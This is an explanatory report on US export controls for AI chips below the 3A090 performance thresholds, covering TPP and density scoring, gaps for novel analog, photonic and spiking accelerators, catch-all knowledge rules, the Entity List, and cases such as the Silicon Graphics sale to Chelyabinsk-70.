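# End-use and end-user export controls for AI hardware below performance thresholds

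## Performance thresholds and the hardware that falls below them

Export controls are legal restrictions on sending goods, software and technology abroad. The United States applies them to most commercial products through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The EAR also cover dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses, such as advanced chips for artificial intelligence. BIS controls these chips mainly through parametric controls, which depend on a measured technical property. A chip whose performance reaches a set threshold needs an export licence for China and many other destinations.

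The EAR also has end-use controls, which require a licence because of what someone will do with an item, and end-user controls, which require one because of who takes part in the transaction. Either kind is a catch-all control if it covers items that the control list does not identify by their technical properties. These rules matter most for hardware that does useful AI work but scores low on the official measure or has no clear score. The main example is novel accelerators, which are chips that compute by unconventional means such as light, analog circuits or spiking neurons.

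### The control list and its reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes controlled items in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. According to the bureau's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure*, the 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories, and the A for equipment, assemblies and components, one of five groups. The remaining digits distinguish the entry from others and suggest the reason for control. Numbers from 000 to 099 normally mark national security controls, but BIS controls 3A090 for regional stability and anti-terrorism reasons. An exporter who finds an item in an entry checks the reasons for control against a chart of countries and, if the chart shows that a licence is required, looks for an exception.

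Goods that are subject to the EAR but not listed in any entry are classified as EAR99. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Classification ECCN*, a guide for the university's own exporters, these are mostly low-technology consumer goods and generally need no licence, except in specific circumstances. A laboratory's experimental processor can also be EAR99. A chip that does not meet the criteria for 3A090 may instead fall under a less restrictive entry such as 3A991, which covers many ordinary processors and requires a licence for only a few destinations, not including China.

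These controls apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that includes everything inside the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. A foreign-made product is also included if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations. For some sensitive goods, any amount is enough. An item that is subject to the EAR needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one.

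A foreign direct product rule can also place foreign-made goods under the EAR because US technology, software or tools went into making them. The rule for advanced computing covers only chips that meet the description in 3A090 or a related entry. The chip must also be a product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant whose major equipment is such a product. For a chip made in Taiwan, the performance threshold therefore determines whether the exporter needs a licence and often whether US law applies to the chip at all. A foreign-made chip just below the threshold falls outside this rule, so BIS needs another legal basis to control it.

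### How BIS scores a chip

The numbers in 3A090 rest on two quantities, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines in full. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total (D = A × B + C), and neural network computation consists largely of this step. The 2 in the TPP formula follows an industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the figure on a datasheet. Bit length is the width of the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip can work at several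 widths, the highest resulting TPP counts. BIS uses the speed for dense matrices, not the higher speed makers often advertise for sparse ones, where the chip skips zeros.

The other quantity is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area, in square millimetres

The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors. In these transistors, the channel that carries the current stands up from the silicon surface, usually as a fin, instead of lying flat as it does in a planar transistor. Manufacturers moved to the non-planar design at about the 16/14-nanometre generation.

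| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2400 to below 4800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added the density test in October 2023 as part of its revision of the first chip controls, issued in October 2022. Without the test, a buyer could avoid the controls by replacing one large chip with several small, efficient ones. The 5.92 threshold is roughly the score of a chip with a TPP of 4800 and a die of 811 square millimetres, close to the largest die that standard lithography can print. A larger die lowers the score. A chip with a TPP of 1600 therefore falls under a.2 if its counted area is 270 square millimetres or less, under b.2 if the area is above 270 and up to 500,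 and under neither if it is larger.

Nvidia advertises its H200, a widely used data-centre processor, for example, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying the lower figure by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the a.1 threshold. The TPP is the same at 16 bits because the bit length doubles and the chip runs half as fast. Dividing the TPP by the logic die's area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19.4.

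Nvidia also designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, to fall below the thresholds. It performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and, on a die of the same size, a density of about 2.9. Its TPP is 32 points below the b.1 threshold, and its density is slightly below the b.2 threshold. Because the thresholds are published, exporters know exactly what they may sell, and chip designers can design to them.

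An exporter whose chip crosses a threshold must apply for a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may still grant. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in January 2026 BIS moved applications for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200. The list of destinations has also changed. Since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips have needed a licence for three country groups, including D:5 (countries under US arms embargo, such as China), and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions no change to the performance thresholds in its summary.

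Paragraphs a and b of 3A090 also exclude any chip with a TPP below 4800 that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. This adds a small test of purpose to the parametric entry, so a modest accelerator sold for cameras or laptops can fall outside it on that ground alone.

### Four ways below or outside the thresholds

The metric suits processors like the H200, which are made with a recent manufacturing process and do digital arithmetic at a fixed width. Novel accelerators differ from these in several ways, often for engineering reasons unrelated to export law.

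Some chips perform operations that nobody can clearly count. 3A090 applies to integrated circuits with one or more "digital processing units", a phrase the entry doesn't define, and TPP is calculated from the rate of multiply-accumulate operations. In an analog in-memory chip, each memory cell stores a number as an electrical conductance. The circuit applies voltages to a row of cells, and the current through each cell is the product of its voltage and conductance. These currents add up on a shared wire. An engineer can still count cells and cycles to calculate a rate, but this is much harder when the circuit feeds its output back and settles directly on the solution to a set of equations.

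Zuo and colleagues at Peking University (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving*, built a solver of this kind from resistive memory chips made on a 40-nanometre process. Each cell holds only 3 bits, but the team inverted 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision by repeatedly computing a rough analog solution and correcting it. They estimate that the approach could reach a thousand times the throughput of leading digital processors at equal precision. This is weak evidence of a rival to the H200, because the estimate is projected from a very small demonstration and matrix inversion is not the main computation in a language model. It does illustrate the accounting problem, since a throughput stated as a multiple of a digital processor's cannot be entered into the TPP formula.

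An unusual design does not by itself exempt a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notes to 3A090 list neural processors and in-memory processors among the types of chip the entry includes, but these chips must still contain a digital processing unit and meet the performance thresholds. Most analog chips have digital converters and control logic, and a strict official could argue that these count as a digital processing unit. A designer could answer that these circuits do none of the multiplication.

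Low precision also reduces the score, because TPP scales with bit length. To reach 4800, a chip needs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 600 trillion at 8 bits and 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. This scaling is reasonable for ordinary digital chips, since narrower multipliers take less silicon. It suits analog hardware less well. Noise limits how finely a light beam or a current can represent a number, so the "bit length" of the operation is partly a matter of judgement.

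*Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), by Ahmed and colleagues at the US company Lightmatter, describes an optical processor that joins photonic chips, which multiply with light, to digital control chips made on a 12-nanometre process. Lightmatter reports 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format that shares one scale factor across a block of numbers. Taken at face value, that is a TPP of about 1,050, well under the lowest threshold of 1,600. If BIS decided that the multiplications really ran at 8 bits, the score would fall to about 520. Either score is less than a tenth of the H200's, so the threshold is arguably working as intended by excluding a weak processor.

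The density test has a gap for chips made on older manufacturing processes. Optical and analog designs gain little from the smallest transistors, and many use planar processes of 22 nanometres or more. If every die in a package is planar, the applicable die area is zero, so the density formula divides by zero, and the entry does not address this case. On the most natural reading, the chip has no performance density, and the paragraphs that depend on density (a.2, b.1 and b.2) do not apply. Only a.1 remains, so the chip could have a TPP just below 4800 without being listed. A comparable chip with finned transistors would need a licence from a TPP of 1600 or 2400 upwards, depending on its density.

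Packages that mix planar and non-planar dies can have the opposite result. If a large planar photonic die sits on top of a small non-planar control die, only the control die's area counts, and dividing by that small area raises the density. Planar dies therefore help a designer avoid the density threshold only if the package contains no non-planar dies.

The remaining gap comes from scoring chips one at a time. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,590 each would match the total TPP of one H200, and 3A090 might cover none of them. The entries for computers do not close this gap, because they depend on whether the machine contains a chip that itself meets 3A090. Conventional AI hardware loses performance in such a substitution, since chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange data and the links between them become the bottleneck. Spiking hardware loses less on the work it suits,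 because its artificial neurons send brief pulses and stay idle in between, and its designers plan to spread a network over hundreds of chips.

Zhejiang University's Darwin 3 is a spiking chip made on a planar 22-nanometre process that can simulate about 2.35 million neurons. In August 2025 the university presented Darwin Monkey, a machine that links 960 of these chips to simulate more than two billion neurons on roughly 2,000 watts. The university reports performance in neurons and synapses, which cannot be converted into TPP. These counts are also a poor guide to how fast the machine could train or run a mainstream AI model, and nothing suggests that it comes near a cluster of H200s at either task. Still, a control-list entry based on technical parameters could hardly cover Darwin 3, because its operations are hard to count, its process is planar and each chip is modest.

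### Rules that do not depend on the chip's own performance

BIS could respond by rewriting the metric for each new kind of hardware. The EAR already contain rules that avoid the question.

An end-use control can cover an unlisted chip because of where it is going. For example, the foreign direct product rule for supercomputers depends on the capacity and size of the whole machine, and the chip need not appear in 3A090. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it comes from specified US technology, software or plant equipment and the exporter has "knowledge" that it will go into a supercomputer in China or Macau. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. The data-centre control of November 2026 is narrower. As Morrison Foerster describes it, it covers only chips in 3A090 and related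 items, so a data centre full of unlisted accelerators would not trigger it.

End-user controls apply to named organisations. Exports to organisations on BIS's Entity List need a licence, and for some of them BIS has added foreign direct product rules that, like the supercomputer rule, set no performance condition for the chip. These rules apply if the exporter knows that an organisation they cover is buying the chip, ordering it or taking part in the deal in some other role.

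BIS can also require a licence regardless of what the exporter knew, by sending the company an "is informed" notice that a given export needs one. The notice applies even if the control list does not require a licence. BIS used this power in April 2025 on Nvidia's H20, which fell below the published thresholds.

A foundry, or a company that packages and tests chips made by others (an OSAT), must presume that certain logic chips are controlled AI chips under 3A090.a until it meets a stated condition, such as showing that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* limits this presumption to logic chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. Lightmatter's package has about 50 billion transistors, so a foundry making a similar one for an unknown designer would have to treat it as a controlled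 chip despite its low TPP. The presumption does not cover the Peking solver's 40-nanometre chips or the 22-nanometre Darwin 3 because they are made with older processes, which is also why they have no performance density.

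## 1990 to 2014: catch-all rules and the exporter's knowledge

In 1990 four industrial furnaces were crated for shipment from the United States to Iraq, which said it would use them to make artificial limbs for war victims. US officials believed that the furnaces together would have made a first-rate production line for atomic bomb and missile parts, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, congressional testimony from a research group that favours strict controls. The White House stopped the shipment at the last minute. It had to step in because Cocom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls, had dropped thirty categories of equipment from its lists on 1 July.

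*"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), by a Commerce Department official, explains that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Meanwhile, the department was removing controls on goods as the Cold War ended, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in 1999. A control list short enough to suit ordinary trade would inevitably omit goods that a weapons programme could use.

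The White House (1990) announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990 and planned to put it into effect by 16 February 1991. Since the early 1980s, exporters had needed a licence for otherwise uncontrolled goods intended for nuclear weapons work. The initiative extended that requirement to goods intended for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons. It also put 50 chemicals under worldwide control and set penalties for US citizens who knowingly helped such weapons programmes. In the same statement, the White House approved several of the long-delayed applications to export fast computers to Brazil, India and China, on condition of strict safeguards against military use.

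Nilsson estimated that over 95 per cent of US exports were goods not on the control list. A catch-all rule could apply to any of them, but only if the exporter "knew" of the forbidden use or the government had "informed" the exporter of it.

*Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, records exporters' objections to this rule. Companies argued that it made them do intelligence work on their own customers, that criminals would not apply for licences, and that a weapons programme could buy the same goods elsewhere. Only Germany and Japan had a comparable rule. Its defenders gave the example of a supplier who receives an order for parts suited to calutrons, the magnetic machines Iraq had used to enrich uranium. The supplier might well guess the purpose but, without the rule, would have no duty to tell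 anyone.

By 1994 the government had apparently penalised no company for failing to seek a licence under the knowledge rule, while its notices to exporters had stopped questionable sales. The notices therefore probably accounted for most of the controls' known effect in the early years, although nobody can count the sales that cautious exporters turned down. The agency discussed keeping the notices and dropping the knowledge test, an option Germany seemed ready to accept for European Union rules, but the United States kept both.

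### What counts as knowledge

The EAR define knowledge more broadly than everyday speech does. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, people know of a circumstance if they are positive that it exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if they have "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. The EAR treat "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of the same term. In the early 1990s, however, "reason to know" applied to nuclear uses and made that rule stricter than the one for missiles and chemical weapons.

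It is less clear whether a merely careless seller counts as having knowledge. A seller who missed an obvious warning, without deliberately ignoring or avoiding it, was arguably never aware of a high probability of prohibited use. But in law, "reason to know" often refers to what a sensible person would have concluded from the same facts, and on that reading carelessness might be enough.

*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document dating from December 1993, gives exporters a procedure centred on red flags, which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that goods may be heading for an improper use, user or destination. Examples include a buyer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, a buyer who offers cash for an expensive item that customers normally finance, and a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. BIS has since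 added more technical flags, including some for chip foundries.

A company generally has no duty to verify what a customer tells it unless a red flag appears in the information it receives. If one does, the company must ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination, and then reconsider everything it has learned. It can go ahead if the answers explain the flag. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application, and wait. If it ships anyway, BIS may find that it had knowledge.

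A company cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding information about the end use. Telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning it is "self-blinding", and BIS usually counts such a policy as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so the guidance calls for procedures that bring suspicious facts to senior staff.

The guidance includes a disclaimer that it "does not change or interpret the EAR". The Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) proposed deleting that sentence and creating a safe harbour that would protect exporters from liability if they met set conditions, but the sentence remains. An exporter who follows every step therefore has a good but not guaranteed defence.

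### Notices and the Entity List

Exporters also complained early on that they could not tell which buyers worried the government. According to Nilsson, the government responded with the "is informed" procedure. Under the current text of the nuclear catch-all, the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, BIS can write to a company directly or amend the regulations to require a licence for a specific export, or for all exports of specified items to a certain end user.

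To notify a company that an export needs a licence, BIS must see an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the item in the forbidden activity or divert it to that activity. This is a lower standard than the high probability in the definition of knowledge. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give a notice to an individual company. The notice can be oral, but a signed written version must follow within two working days. An exporter who has received no notice still needs a licence if it has knowledge.

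A letter binds only the company that receives it. Firms told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had lost customers this way to competitors that had not been informed and kept selling, and Commerce officials admitted that they had sometimes warned exporters selectively. Publishing the names would be fairer, but it could expose intelligence sources and damage a buyer's reputation on a mistaken suspicion, and a front company on the list could close and reopen under another name. Commerce also refused when government experts wanted to warn computer companies about particular sites, saying that US policy was not to name such sites in friendly countries, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Rein In Technology Exports*.

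In 1997 the department began publishing the Entity List, which at first named organisations connected with weapons of mass destruction. Nilsson explained that every exporter counts as informed once a name is on the list. *EAR Part 744*, a BIS training presentation by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, accordingly treats the list as public notice and a letter as specific notice. The grounds for listing are now much wider. Officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. They need not show that it ever misused a US product.

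### Violations with and without knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* distinguishes several kinds of violation, which differ in what the government must show about the exporter's state of mind.

| Conduct | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Exporting without a required licence, or otherwise breaking the EAR | No particular state of mind |
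| Selling, shipping, financing or servicing an item connected with a violation | Knowledge of the violation |
| Acting to evade the EAR | Intent to evade |
| Committing a violation as a crime | Wilfulness |

A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. In other cases, BIS can impose civil fines or bar a company from exporting.

Liability in the first row is strict for listed goods. A company that miscalculates a chip's total processing performance and ships it to China without the required licence has committed a violation, even if the mistake was honest. For an unlisted chip, the seller's knowledge is part of what creates the licence requirement, so a seller without that knowledge needs no licence and breaks no rule. An "is informed" notice removes this difference because it imposes the requirement whatever the seller believes.

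### An order from an unknown trading company

Suppose a US company makes an optical accelerator that no control-list entry describes and is therefore EAR99. A Singapore trading company that the seller has never heard of orders forty boards. The seller would not normally need a licence to export them to Singapore, so whether it needs one here depends on what it knows about where the boards will end up.

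An unfamiliar customer is not in itself evidence of a forbidden use. If the buyer names a hospital that wants the boards for medical imaging, and nothing else looks odd, the seller may accept the explanation and ship. If the explanation is false, the buyer has probably violated the EAR, which prohibit false statements made to bring about an export, including statements made through someone else.

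Now suppose the buyer has almost no business history, declines installation and training, and gives a freight forwarder's warehouse as the final destination. All of these are on BIS's list of red flags. A smuggler would fit this description, but so would a small reseller with its own technicians. The red flags oblige the seller to ask who will use the boards and for what, but they don't establish knowledge. If the answers are evasive, the prudent course is to stop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

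Even so, a catch-all applies only to the uses it names. An exporter may suspect that a buyer is hiding something without being aware that the boards will probably go to a nuclear weapons programme. The hidden customer might be a private AI company in China, and exporting an EAR99 board to that company might not require a licence. This weakens the knowledge test especially for novel accelerators, because they have many innocent uses and an order reveals little about which one the buyer intends.

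The buyer then replies that the boards are for simulations at a physics institute, and one of the seller's engineers recognises the address as that of a nuclear weapons laboratory. BIS can attribute the engineer's awareness to the company, so the seller now has knowledge of a high probability of nuclear use and needs a licence, even though the board is not on any list. If a manager tells the engineer to forget the address and ships the boards, that is conscious disregard of a known fact.

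According to Tongele and colleagues, the general control on military end uses in China covers only certain control-list entries, including the ordinary processors in 3A991. It does not cover an EAR99 board unless BIS sends a notice. Without that notice, even a seller who is certain that a Chinese army unit will use the board needs no licence under that rule. A separate control on military intelligence users does cover every item subject to the EAR, and an Entity List entry could also require a licence.

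The test applies to what the seller knows at the time of export. If the seller learns about the weapons laboratory a month after delivery, its own shipment does not become unlawful. But if the trading company broke the rules by passing the boards on, the seller commits a violation by repairing them once it knows this.

### The sale to Chelyabinsk-70

The knowledge test came under strain in the mid-1990s, when the Clinton administration raised the performance limits for licence-free sales of fast computers. The Wisconsin Project reports that under the previous administration, any computer above 12.5 million operations per second needed a licence for Russia or China. The new limit was 7 billion, or 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), for buyers that were not nuclear, chemical, missile or military sites. The exporter decided whether a sale met that condition.

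This also made violations harder to prove. Before the change, exporting without a licence was enough to prove one. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, part of a congressional inquiry into technology transfers to China, states that the Commerce Department afterwards had to show that the exporter had misused the exception and had known, or had reason to know, that the end user would be engaged in military or weapons proliferation work.

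In September 1996 the California computer maker Silicon Graphics shipped four machines without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, the laboratory that had developed most of Russia's nuclear warheads. At almost the same time, the White House turned down applications from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell similar computers to the same laboratory, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*. Those two competitors therefore learned from their applications that the government considered the laboratory an unacceptable customer.

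*U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) gives the four computers' combined speed as just over 4,400 MTOPS, or about 1,100 each, so even together they were well below the 7,000 limit. The sale was unlawful because of the buyer. Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, rather than US inspectors, revealed the purchase, at a press conference on 13 January 1997. Russia wanted the computers to simulate nuclear explosions. Silicon Graphics (1997) responded that when it shipped them, it understood they were for environmental research.

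The case took six years to settle. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges on 6 January 2003, according to *Don't Let This Happen to You!!!* (2003), a government collection of cases meant to warn exporters. The company agreed to a $1 million criminal fine and paid the maximum civil penalty of $182,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the civil penalty for the Russian sale and for other charges, including illegal computer exports to Israel.

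IBM's Moscow subsidiary had settled a similar case earlier. In 1996 it sold 17 computers to another Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, and told IBM's headquarters that they were for oil-field research. *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998) reports that the subsidiary admitted having had reason to believe the machines would help to design, build or test nuclear weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) also reports a civil penalty of $171,000 and a two-year export ban, which the bureau suspended. Russia declined to return the computers.

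These cases established that a company could face criminal penalties for selling computers that would have needed no licence for an ordinary civilian buyer. They are weaker precedents for the trading company in Singapore because both customers were well-known weapons laboratories. Both companies also pleaded guilty, so no trial tested how much a seller must suspect before that suspicion counts as knowledge.

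### Visits after shipment and a new measure of speed

After the Russian sales, Congress added checks that did not rely on the exporter's judgement alone. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, signed in November 1997, required exporters to notify the government before sending computers of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a group of countries that included Russia and China. It also required officials to verify fast computers after shipment and exporters to report on them.

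China resisted on-site visits until June 1998, when a new agreement let US officials request access to some machines, with substantial limits on both the requests and the visits. An inspector could confirm that a computer was where the exporter had said it would be, but not what it was calculating. A visit could therefore reveal that a machine had been moved to a weapons laboratory, but would probably miss one that stayed at a university and ran the laboratory's simulations. End-use checks today have much the same problem.

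The performance limits were also becoming less effective. In the 1990s, Johnston pointed out in *The Nonproliferation Review* that buyers could reach supercomputer speeds by running widely available processors in parallel. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) still didn't replace the official measure, composite theoretical performance, until April 2006. By then, the 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, had agreed on a new formula.

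BIS gave two main reasons for replacing the old measure. It rated clusters of cheap processors as equal to specialised vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and which BIS considered more important for national security. It also counted operations on short numbers, which overstated the scientific capability of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two.

The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the speed of vector processors by 0.9 and the speed of other processors by 0.3. BIS set the licensing threshold at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a vector machine reaches at about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second and a non-vector machine at 2.5 trillion.

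The choice suited weapons simulations, which need long, precise numbers, but neural networks mostly run on the short operations that BIS had just excluded. A chip that works only in 8-bit arithmetic has an adjusted peak performance of zero, however fast it is. BIS had to count short operations again when it wrote the 2022 AI chip thresholds.

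## 2015 to 2021: the Entity List and Chinese supercomputing

A better measure of computer speed did little to stop a buyer who could build a fast machine from ordinary parts. China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which the country's Central Military Commission supervises, built TianHe-2 from 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Xeon Phi coprocessors, which handled the heaviest arithmetic. TianHe-2 was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. An ordinary civilian customer in China could buy either chip without a US licence. In February 2015 BIS instead restricted the buyer by adding NUDT to the Entity List.

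### How a listing works

The End-User Review Committee decides who is on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member agency can propose a change, and the committee reviews the list every year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add an organisation but a unanimous vote to remove or modify an entry, so a single agency can block a removal. Read literally, the rule also makes it harder to add an alias to an existing entry than to list a new organisation.

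BIS gives no warning before a listing takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the rule that named NUDT, explains that a buyer with advance notice could rush through its purchases or set up new aliases and addresses. A listed organisation can ask for removal under a procedure that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) wrote into the EAR. The 2015 rule also removed a German entry because an unrelated company of the same name was losing business over it.

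A listing creates a licence requirement whenever the organisation buys an item, receives it on the way to someone else, or is its final recipient or end user. For NUDT and the other supercomputing organisations, the requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, with no licence exceptions. Some entries are narrower. In an older copy of the list in the University of Georgia's *Export Control*, the entry for Northwestern Polytechnical University excludes EAR99 goods and some lightly controlled categories. Under that entry, an EAR99 accelerator could go to the university without a licence unless another rule required one.

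Each entry also sets a review policy for licence applications. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits, while under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them to approve it.

When the buyer is listed, the Entity List is the broadest control in the EAR on a novel accelerator, short of an embargo. If Lightmatter shipped one of its optical processors from the United States to NUDT, it would need a licence just as Nvidia would for an H200, even though the optical processor scores well below the thresholds. The requirement would apply whether or not the processor contains a digital processing unit, and however many bits a light beam carries. If an unlisted university in the same city ordered the same processor, the Entity List would not apply, and only narrower rules, such as those on weapons and military intelligence, could stop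 the sale.

The item must also be subject to the EAR. A foreign company that made an optical chip with little US content could generally sell it to NUDT until October 2022, when BIS applied a foreign direct product rule to some of the supercomputing entries.

The Entity List also did not automatically cover subsidiaries. A separate company owned by a listed organisation could buy US goods without a licence unless the parent was also a party to the deal, so BIS had to name subsidiaries one at a time. It listed the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, in 1997. In June 2020 it added ten organisations that the academy owned or ran, and 17 aliases, to the entry, according to *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, Wall Street Journal, 2023). Six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur each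 needed an entry in 2025, OODA Loop reports. Later that year BIS issued a rule to cover companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones, which added more than 20,000 companies by The Wire China's count (2025).

### The listings of 2015, 2019 and 2021

| Effective date | Organisations | Grounds | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2015 | NUDT; supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | US parts in TianHe computers, which BIS believed served nuclear explosive activities | Case by case |
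| 24 June 2019 | Sugon; Higon; two Chengdu Haiguang companies; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Military links of Sugon and the institute; Sugon's ownership ties to the other three | Presumption of denial |
| 8 April 2021 | Phytium; Sunway Microelectronics; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center; supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | Purchases of US items for activities supporting China's military or weapons programmes | Presumption of denial |

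The chips that the 2015 listing kept from NUDT were far below any threshold BIS has since set for AI. Each Xeon Phi in TianHe-2 performed about one trillion 64-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of about 64 under today's formula, compared with a minimum of 1,600 in 3A090. The government was worried about the machine that could be built by combining 48,000 of them.

BIS had apparently imposed a licence requirement on Intel before it published the Entity List additions. Intel said in April 2015 that the Commerce Department had told it in August 2014 that it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied for one, and the department refused. The August notification looks like an "is informed" notice, and the listing then extended the requirement to every exporter.

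The 2019 listings moved on to the companies that built supercomputers and designed their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) named Sugon, the Jiangnan institute and NUDT as the leaders of China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations per second. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and a research institute of the People's Liberation Army owned the Jiangnan institute. The only case against Higon and the two Chengdu companies was that Sugon owned most of Higon, which held stakes in the other two. One of the Chengdu companies, also known as Hygon, designed server processors with technology from the US chipmaker AMD, so its listing restricted the supply of US know-how as well as goods.

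In the same rule, BIS reported that NUDT had kept buying after 2015 under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four unlisted addresses. The committee added the alias and the addresses to NUDT's entry, which by then carried a presumption of denial.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the first Trump administration's chip controls as mostly "actor-based", and the Biden administration at first continued this approach. In April 2021 it added to the Entity List Phytium, which supplies processors for the TianHe series, two designers of the rival Sunway processors, and four more supercomputing centres. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo explained in the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) that developing many, perhaps almost all, modern weapons depends on supercomputing.

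That reasoning could apply to nearly any large computer. A press report reproduced by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) described the trade as legal but hard to regulate, because a chip for a commercial data centre can also power a military supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the same justification for all seven organisations, that they support military actors, military modernisation "and/or" weapons programmes, so an outsider can't tell from it what any one of them, such as the Shenzhen centre, had done.

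### Did the listings speed up Chinese chips?

Critics argue that export controls encourage China to develop its own technology sooner. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* describes a continuing dispute among industry experts and officials over whether controls have held China back or are backfiring in this way.

The usual example is Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer at the Wuxi centre. It became the world's fastest in June 2016, sixteen months after the United States added NUDT to the Entity List. It had 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and ran at 93,000 trillion operations per second, nearly three times the speed of TianHe-2.

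The timing makes this weak evidence. Designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it takes years, so the project must have been well advanced by February 2015. The Jinan centre had already installed a smaller machine with an earlier Sunway processor in 2011. The listing probably didn't cause TaihuLight, but TaihuLight showed that China could build a leading supercomputer without US processors, which limits what a listing could achieve.

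The restrictions clearly changed the hardware NUDT used in TianHe-2, and they lost Intel sales. The university had planned to upgrade the machine with newer Intel coprocessors. When it could not get them, it developed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and finished the upgrade later than planned.

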